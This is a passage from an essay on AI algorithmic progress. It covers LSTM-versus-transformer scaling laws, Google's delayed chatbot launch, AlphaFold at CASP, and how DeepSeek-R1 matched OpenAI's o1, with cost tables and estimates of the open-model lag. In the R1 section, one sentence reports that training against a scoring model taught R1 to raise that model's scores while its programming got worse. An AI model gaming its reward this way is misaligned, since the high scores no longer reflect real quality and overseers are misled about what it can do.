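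So they trained LSTMs, 2017-style transformers and modern transformers at many sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

The floor of 1.9 corresponds to the 1.69 in the DeepMind formula. The exponent *α*, which determines how fast the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017 transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it much more than all the component changes since 2017 combined.

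A difference in exponents means that the advantage grows with compute. A modern transformer needs about 10¹⁵ operations to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as many. To reach 4.4, the transformer needs roughly 27 times its earlier budget, and the LSTM now needs 29 times as much as the transformer. Setting the two curves equal gives the general rule:

advantage ∝ *C*^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39

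Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. The correction to Kaplan's advice is another, since by the study's calculation it made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but an increasing difference at larger sizes.

Extended to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the results look like this:

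| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Measured this way, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, which suggests long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

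This supports the idea of occasional breakthroughs, but much of the 352 came from spending more on an idea people already had. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips, its measured progress relative to LSTMs would have kept rising every year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever larger transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats methods whose advantage grows with scale as moderate evidence that restricting research on algorithms without restricting compute would not work.

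### How far to trust the 88%

The total of 3,360 depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest experiments used perhaps 10¹⁷ operations, and the total is for a scale about 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two big changes account for most of the total throughout that range, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total itself.

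Other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. Researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs match transformers early in a passage and fall behind later, so the short passages probably understate the transformer's advantage. The study also did not test data selection, and it assumes that developers switched from one rule for balancing model size and data to the other.

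Steven Byrnes, whose scenario of a small team suddenly building superintelligence appeared earlier, draws a stronger conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He agrees that better data, longer inputs and new kinds of training matter, but counts them separately. He thinks this history suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. If so, a new paradigm could mature very fast.

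Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, and his readers raised good objections. One listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the study had not tested, including a training method that might be worth a factor of two by itself. One of the study's authors replied that these fell outside its period, which ends in mid-2023. Estimates that count everything are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. That figure includes gains from better data and applies to catching up, not to advancing the frontier. Byrnes's estimate for the core method could therefore be right even if total progress is far faster.

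### What a small group could have seen

Small groups are especially likely to miss ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale. A new method might be just as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁷ operations, about three hours' work for one of the 2017 chips. If its advantage then grew as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be almost 90 times as efficient as the transformer at 10²² operations. A group that tested it only at 10¹⁷ would see no benefit and would probably drop it.

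The group could do better by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, no more than the transformer's inventors had. But their totals ranged widely, which suggests that such tests can reveal little about the eventual gain. A small group might learn that its method improves with scale but be unable to show that it justifies an enormous training run.

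The transformer's advantage was easy to detect, because it outperformed earlier models after only 12 hours of training. The error in Kaplan's advice was harder to find. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected it sooner because it did little harm until models became huge, and because finding it meant training many expensive models. Only a few organisations could have done that in 2022. The advantage of being a large organisation may therefore differ greatly between discoveries, even within one line of research.

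However, a group does not always need the largest budget to benefit. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model whose final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek benefited most from innovations that work best at scale, so its scale was evidently large enough.

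### Why Google waited

Google had the compute to train large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that training LaMDA, Google's conversational model, took about 1.8 times as many operations as training GPT-3, and that training PaLM took about eight times as many. Google had published papers on both models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was also using BERT, a transformer, in its search engine by 2019. But it held back from releasing a general chatbot to the public until March 2023, when it opened Bard in response to ChatGPT. By the end of that year, all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google.

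Economists call one explanation for this kind of delay the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose an old product earns $10 billion a year, and a new one would earn $12 billion but wipe out the old one. The incumbent would gain $2 billion a year by launching it, while a newcomer would gain $12 billion. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertising around search results. Google earned more than half its revenue from that advertising, while OpenAI had no such business to lose.

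Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered a different reason in 1990, based on the history of the machines that print circuits on silicon. Leading firms repeatedly failed when a new machine used familiar parts in a new arrangement, which Henderson and Clark called architectural innovation. The firms had organised their teams and habits around the old arrangement, so their engineers misjudged the new one. The transformer fits the description, since attention and most of its other parts already existed, but Google invented it and adopted it quickly. The theory fits the chatbot better, because Google had built its search teams around ranking web pages.

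In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen argued that well-run firms miss some technologies because they listen to their best customers, who have no use for a product that is worse by the usual standards. Early chatbots often made things up, which is a more serious fault in a search engine than in an experiment from a little-known company. Christensen's explanation seems at least as plausible as Arrow's, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside, since fear for Google's reputation and fear for its advertising would both have made the company cautious.

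There is also a good argument that incumbents should move first. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that Arrow's comparison leaves out what happens if a rival gets the invention. Suppose the rival would then earn $5 billion a year and the incumbent's profit would fall to $4 billion. By acting first, the incumbent earns $12 billion instead of $4 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $8 billion a year for the invention, while the rival would pay at most $5 billion. The incumbent gains more than the rival from getting the invention whenever competition would reduce the two firms' combined profits.

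Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends most is certain to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if the timing of success is random, an incumbent may again invest less than a challenger, because an early success cuts short its existing profits. Research on new ideas is closer to her model, while scaling up a design that already works is closer to theirs. An incumbent that believes it has no serious rival will behave as Arrow predicted, and may change course abruptly when one appears.

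Google's behaviour fits that pattern. Its managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in April 2023 it announced the merger of its two AI groups. It had its own AI chips, a huge income and products with billions of users, so it could compete despite starting late. Its Gemini 3 model led many public comparisons in November 2025, and early the next month Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI.

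## AlphaFold, 2018 to 2021: a company laboratory enters an academic field and wins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. For half a century researchers, most of them at universities, tried to calculate the shape from that order. DeepMind first entered the field's main contest in 2018 and won. Two years later, the predictions of its second program, AlphaFold 2, were so close to the experimental shapes that the organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins.

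### A blind test every two years

In the early 1990s, several groups reported successful predictions of protein shapes that they may already have known. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have not yet published. Entrants predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction. These tests have given the field a cleaner record of progress than most technologies have.

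The usual score depends on how far each residue is from its true position when the predicted shape lies over the real one:

score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom), *P*₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 97, the score is 78. A random shape scores about 20, one that is right overall scores about 50, and one as accurate as an experiment scores above 95, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

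Programs did best on proteins with a relative of known shape, which could serve as a template. The best scores on the hardest proteins, which have no such relative, were roughly these:

| Contest | Best scores on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 (essentially random) |
| 2016 | 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 85 |

AlphaFold 2's median score across all proteins was 92.4. Another group did better on only four of the 96 targets, according to the organisers' report, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

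The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the anonymous group had cheated. Lupas's team tested this with a protein whose shape it had failed for almost a decade to work out from X-ray data, so nobody could have known the answer. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the team solved the structure easily.

### Two years early, or thirty

The size of the jumps depends on which earlier trend they are compared with. From 1994 to 2016 the best score on the hardest proteins rose by about 0.9 points a year. At that rate the 20 points gained in 2018 would have taken 22 years instead of two. But scores stalled for most of that period, and progress had sped up shortly before DeepMind arrived. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), an essay by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard researcher who had entered the same contest, compares AlphaFold's gain with the average gain from 2012 to 2016. By that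 measure, AlphaFold made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one.

| Trend | Years early, 2018 | Years early, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 1994, in points | 20 | 13 |
| Average since 1994, logarithm of the gap to 100 | 29 | 32 |
| Pace of 2012 to 2016, in points | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the same kind of logarithmic scale as the AlexNet estimates. All these figures are rough because the scores come from curves fitted to many different proteins. By AI Impacts' definitions, both results were moderate jumps relative to the long trend but not the recent one. The recent trend seems fairer for 2018, because about half of that year's improvement was field-wide. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, also gained a full contest's worth of progress.

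For 2020, expert expectations may be a better guide than any of these trends. In 2018 AlQuraishi thought programs might get the overall shape right within about four years, but he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 was about eight years early. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He thought AlexNet's result was incremental by comparison.

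Experts were also wrong about which method would work. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy without simulating the forces between atoms. In 2008 CASP had added a category for refining predicted shapes, on the assumption that only such simulations could reach that accuracy. AlQuraishi, who had been inclined to make the same assumption, says that before 2020 nobody knew whether the problem would take a year, a decade or a century.

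### What the two programs were built on

Both versions of AlphaFold used evidence from evolution. When a mutation makes one of two touching residues in a folded protein larger, the other may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. Touching residues therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, even when they are far apart along the chain.

For years this idea gave poor predictions, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. From about 2010 academic groups got round this by fitting all the pairs at once. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning in this work to the 2012 contest. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that deep convolutional networks, the type that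 had won ImageNet, could predict much better which residues touch. AlQuraishi considers this, not AlphaFold, the field's equivalent of AlexNet. The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes that experimenters had determined over several decades, mostly at public expense.

The first AlphaFold predicted distances instead of contacts. Xu had independently taken the same step, but he used only the most likely distance for each pair of residues. DeepMind kept the probability of every possible distance and, leaving out some corrections, gave each candidate shape a cost:

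cost = −(the sum, over all pairs, of log *p*(distance))

A shape gets a low score when the network gave its distances a high probability. The program adjusted the chain little by little to lower this score. DeepMind had started with more complicated methods that assembled a protein from fragments, but found halfway through the 2018 contest that it didn't need them.

AlphaFold 2 was an almost entirely new program. Earlier programs had reduced the related sequences to a table of statistics about pairs of residues. AlphaFold 2 applied attention, the central operation of the transformer, to the sequences themselves, so it could use patterns that involve more than two residues. It produced the final shape directly, and DeepMind trained the whole network to reduce the error in that shape. Producing the shape directly avoids inconsistent distances, a common failure in networks that predict each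 distance separately. Such a network may put residue A 4 ångströms from B, B 4 from C, and A 12 from C, which is impossible because A and C can then be at most 8 ångströms apart.

Much of this had precedents at universities. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had already built programs that learned every step from a protein's sequence to its shape, but these did not perform well because they used less evolutionary information. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in space, but the heavy computation slowed it down. One of AlphaFold 2's main databases also came from outside the company. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the academic Martin Steinegger suggested this huge collection of protein sequences, many of them from microbes in environmental samples.

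### Money, engineering, focus and culture

AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind's team had about ten people in 2018, compared with perhaps a few hundred researchers across dozens of academic groups. In 2020 eighteen people shared first authorship of the team's contest summary. The team trained the final model on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which took about 11 days according to DeepMind's 2021 paper. Even at full speed, those cores could have done only about 7 × 10²¹ operations in that time, roughly a fortieth of the number used to train GPT-3. That was still a lot of computing for a university, and the figure excludes failed experiments.

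In a 2018 essay, AlQuraishi attributed about half of the improvement made by DeepMind's first AlphaFold to simple, good ideas and half to excellent engineering. He thought the team would probably not have found those ideas without the people and computers to try many others quickly.

He criticized academic researchers more harshly. Xu had the better distance predictions and Zhang had the better program for folding the chain, and AlQuraishi believed the two combined might have rivalled AlphaFold. But the groups kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so they shared what they had learned only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share continually. University laboratories also employed almost no well-paid software engineers.

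Large drug companies had even less excuse, because they had far more money than any university group and a direct interest in the answer. Some also held private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain families of proteins. Yet they spent almost nothing on general methods for predicting protein structures. AlQuraishi blamed a narrow focus on individual drug projects and a culture that put off people who were good at machine learning. His tone is frustrated, but the drug companies' failure is good evidence that money alone does not explain AlphaFold's success.

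In his second essay, AlQuraishi credits DeepMind's success first to the particular people on the team. He grants that resources helped, but thinks organisation mattered more. DeepMind's researchers were experienced, had few administrative duties and worked towards one shared result, whereas students and postdocs come and go and need papers of their own. He calls this approach "fast and focused", and thinks it is good for answering questions but not for asking them. Protein prediction suited it unusually well, because CASP had already defined the question, the score and the test, and the archive supplied the data.

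AlQuraishi was comparing himself with a rival that had just beaten him, and one success can't show how much each of the four explanations mattered. The best evidence that money mattered is his own group's experience with heavy computation, but focus and engineering still seem to have mattered more. The academics together had more people and a long head start, but nobody could make them all work on one design.

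### How quickly others caught up

By 2020 the best of the other groups had outperformed the first AlphaFold, and automatic public servers roughly matched the best results of 2018. AlphaFold 2 should have been harder to copy. AlQuraishi criticised DeepMind's talk at the 2020 conference for containing almost no detail, in contrast to the company's openness two years earlier.

In June 2021, about half a year after DeepMind's talk on AlphaFold 2, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which they had built partly from hints in the talk. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than every other program in the 2020 contest, and it could predict a typical protein's shape in about ten minutes on one gaming chip. DeepMind published its full method and code in July, on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Baek and Baker had a great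 advantage over anyone working before December 2020 because they knew the problem could be solved and roughly how.

AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold openly, including the training code, which DeepMind had not released. In 2022 the project matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a model it had trained from scratch. The computing power cost millions of dollars. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026), much of the project's support came from drug companies, whose industry he had attacked in 2018, because they did not want to depend on Google.

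AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules, appeared in May 2024. DeepMind at first kept the model's trained parameters secret. Its head of AI science said the company had to balance access for scientists against the commercial plans of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Six months after AlphaFold 3 appeared, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy.

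### Who leads in 2026

The company did not keep its lead in predicting protein structures. At the 2024 contest an academic entry from China, Yang-Server, did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on both single proteins and complexes of several proteins, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Like most of the successful entries, Yang-Server used AlphaFold methods, and it probably did better because it collected related sequences more carefully. In November 2026 a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories at the next contest, including single proteins and complexes with antibodies. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, explain that the team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best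 result.

Progress has slowed since 2020, partly because the best predictions for single proteins already agree with experiments about as well as the experiments' own errors allow. Results are weaker for other structures. In 2024 deep learning was still no better than older methods at predicting the shapes of RNA, probably because there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from. Some complexes with antibodies also remained hard to predict, since an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history to reveal which residues touch. CASP (2026) devoted its latest round mainly to these harder problems.

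The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, finds the slowdown since AlphaFold 2 frustrating because far more resources went into its successors. He describes AlphaFold 2 as a side project at DeepMind, whereas Isomorphic Labs exists to build on it and has raised $600 million. The comparison is not a fair test of what more funding achieves, because the later problems are harder and have less data. But it fits a pattern in which one change of method brings a large gain and heavy spending afterwards brings smaller ones.

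General-purpose AI models have recently begun to compete too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that leading coding agents predict protein structures reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they cannot. In the debate over such results, Ouyang argued in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that these models rely largely on memorised biological data.

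Companies have kept more of an advantage in predicting how drugs bind to proteins. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every entrant on this task when the organisers ran it for comparison. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a private successor that doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on unfamiliar examples, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. Open models have also improved. In May 2026, Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an open model that it says leads the standard tests for predicting how proteins bind to each other and to antibodies (Biohub, 2026).

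Private data may now matter more than a new model design. The public archive contains perhaps 10,000 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, and drug companies have many more. Five of them trained a shared version of OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 private structures without showing them to each other. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that the shared model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases, compared with about a third for the public version and 40% for Boltz-2, the successor to MIT's model. The shared model also beat the versions each company trained on its own data alone. Outside researchers cannot use it.

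## Reasoning models, 2022 to 2025: a large lab's lead and how quickly it was matched

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, and kept most of its method secret. 130 days later DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published its parameters and a paper explaining the training.

Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, gets a reward if it works and becomes more likely to do it again. AlphaGo had learned Go partly this way. For a language model, the task can be solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass certain tests. The model writes out its working and gives an answer, which a simple program checks. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct answers, without anyone having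 to show it how to reason. Models trained this way learn to write at great length before they answer, often checking a step or abandoning one approach for another.

### Worked examples, then a training loop

Most of the idea was public by March 2022. That January, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models did much better on arithmetic and logic when the prompt included a few examples with the working written out. With eight such examples, PaLM, a very large Google model, set a record on a collection of school maths problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a second program to check its answers.

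Two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a model's written working as training data. The team, from Stanford and Google, asked a model to answer thousands of questions and show its working, then trained the original model on the working that ended in a correct answer. They repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer and asked for working that led there, because otherwise it could never learn from questions it failed.

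The model had only 6 billion parameters, but it scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times as large that had been trained to answer without writing out its reasoning. On addition it scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% when trained on answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their training loop was roughly reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

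Other people were also pursuing the idea behind o1. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. On the day o1 was announced, Jason Rute wrote in a forum thread for people who work on computer-checked proofs, started by van Doorn (2024), that OpenAI's approach was very reminiscent of what already worked in their field. OpenAI was the first to make the idea work in a large general model, much as it had been with the transformer.

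### A large jump on exams, a small one overall

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best high school mathematicians in America, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74%. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 51% to 77%. In programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors, and o1 did better than 89%. The version available to users when the paper came out, o1-preview, solved 45% of the AIME problems.

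These gains were uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a test of visual puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on it. OpenAI's human testers preferred o1-preview for mathematics and programming but not for some writing tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress. Three of them sped up, and their pattern was best described as a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. Those three are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Companies also began using more compute to run their models at around the same time, so the new training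 method may not explain all of the speed-up.

The jump was small by the standards of the survey of 38 trends. In September 2026 Epoch AI calculated that its index of general ability had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. When o1-preview came out, the two trend lines were about 4.7 points apart, roughly nine months of progress at the older pace.

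That comparison slightly understates o1's jump, because the older trend line includes some models released after it. Among earlier models, the record score on the index rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. The smaller o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' formula, that was about two years ahead of the trend. The scores have wide margins of error, but both calculations give far less than ten years. As with AlexNet, the faster trend afterwards mattered more than the initial jump.

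### Sixteen attempts at each question

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that the company had just trained to predict text, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training program compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

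Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that four of 16 attempts are correct. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, whereas STaR discarded wrong attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer right. A base model must therefore succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it.

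R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer throughout, and words such as "wait" became much more common as it went back over its earlier reasoning. Performance jumped at training step 8,200 of 10,400, but that was when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore made a second model, R1, which also trained on readable examples and on general tasks such as writing. Another model had to score the answers to those general tasks, and too much of this training taught R1 to get higher scores from that model while it got worse at programming.

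| Test | GPT-4o | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 32.9% | 63.4% | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.9% | 75.7% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check but fell well short of it on factual knowledge. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The exam took place after R1's training, so memorised questions don't explain the match in mathematics.

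### What $294,000 paid for

People often cite DeepSeek as proof that a small team can match a much larger company. The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors and about 177 others, a rough guide to the size of the staff. That is far more people than worked in the Wrights' workshop or Hinton's group, but few for a company competing with OpenAI.

The published cost of R1 is $294,000, assuming each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. This figure covers the reinforcement learning, on 512 chips, and preparing examples for R1. It leaves out the base model, which cost nearly 20 times as much according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

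| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 chips | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for training R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Some people doubted the figure for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked it with a general formula for training compute and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, so the reported number is plausible. The same estimate puts V3's training at about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is low by the standards of 2024 but roughly nine times as many as GPT-3's.

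Even $5.87 million would cover only repeating the work with every decision already made. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and small-scale trials. The R1 team also tried scoring each step of the working instead of only the answer, and tried the kind of search that AlphaGo used, but neither worked well enough. Its first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME because the models' longer answers became repetitive. The method began to work only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek gives no total cost for this additional work.

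*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, gives some idea of how such trials add up. To choose one setting for one stage of training, its developers ran four versions at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to almost 37,000 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at DeepSeek's price, a quarter of the published cost of R1. They discarded most of the results. Reinforcement learning needs many trials because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work.

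A shortage of advanced chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than a lack of money did. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming bans on advanced chip exports. DeepSeek is therefore a good example of a company with less compute than its rivals, but not of a group with little compute.

Smaller groups don't have to pay both bills, though. Once someone else has released a strong base model, they can test a new idea about reasoning for hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of millions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese company, spent $530,000 on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 chips. Most university groups couldn't afford that, but many start-ups could.

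### What DeepSeek already knew

Like the academics who built RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2, DeepSeek knew that someone else had already succeeded. The announcement of o1 showed that reinforcement learning on written reasoning could produce a huge gain, and it included graphs in which accuracy rose steadily both with more training and with more time spent on each problem. Such graphs give a company good reason to keep going after its first small models fail.

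OpenAI did not publish o1's method, so outsiders had to guess whether it relied on search or on scoring each step. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek had to find out for itself that rewards for correct final answers were enough. It already had part of what it needed, a way of comparing groups of attempts that it had published months before o1 appeared. By December 2024 it was using an early R1 model to produce training examples for V3, so it had a working reasoning model within about three and a half months of OpenAI's announcement.

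DeepSeek may have gained some knowledge from OpenAI's models through its training data. It admits that web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by those models, though it says it did not include them on purpose. To test whether this mattered, it applied its method to a small mathematical model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for a separate version of the same model conventionally trained to follow instructions. Copying o1's working cannot explain that score, though it is far below R1's. The result also suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model could benefit from the method after all if its earlier training had concentrated on mathematics.

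DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, but later. Its success is strong evidence about the resources needed to build one after another lab has done so, but weaker evidence about the resources needed to be first.

Following DeepSeek took even less compute. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its own reasoning models, a technique called distillation. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% after distillation, but only 47.0% when it was trained by reinforcement learning instead. For a group with little compute, copying a stronger model's reasoning was therefore much more effective than repeating the discovery. OpenAI had made this kind of copying harder by hiding o1's reasoning.

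### How far behind the followers are now

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Comparing such models with the best closed ones gives a rough measure of how quickly new methods spread. For each open model, the researcher Sebastian Raschka looked up when a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index of tests. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), R1 was 130 days behind at release, exactly the time since o1-preview came out. Most other leading open models were two to six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

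Other estimates of the gap are a little longer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months in September 2026, judged by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Epoch AI's estimate was about the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking and related tasks, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025.

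The gap between closed and open models has narrowed unevenly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models' lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing after R1, before newer closed reasoning models raised it to 3.3 points. These scores also don't measure how hard a model is to run. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needs at least 64 AI chips, which most people who can download the model don't have.

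These figures measure how soon a rival offers similar performance, however the rival achieves it. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, which would shorten the gap without any new research. The figures also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out any months its developer spent using it privately. Even so, a lead of three to seven months is short compared with the Wrights' lead of more than three years over their European rivals.

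### The olympiad forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict, among other things, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%.

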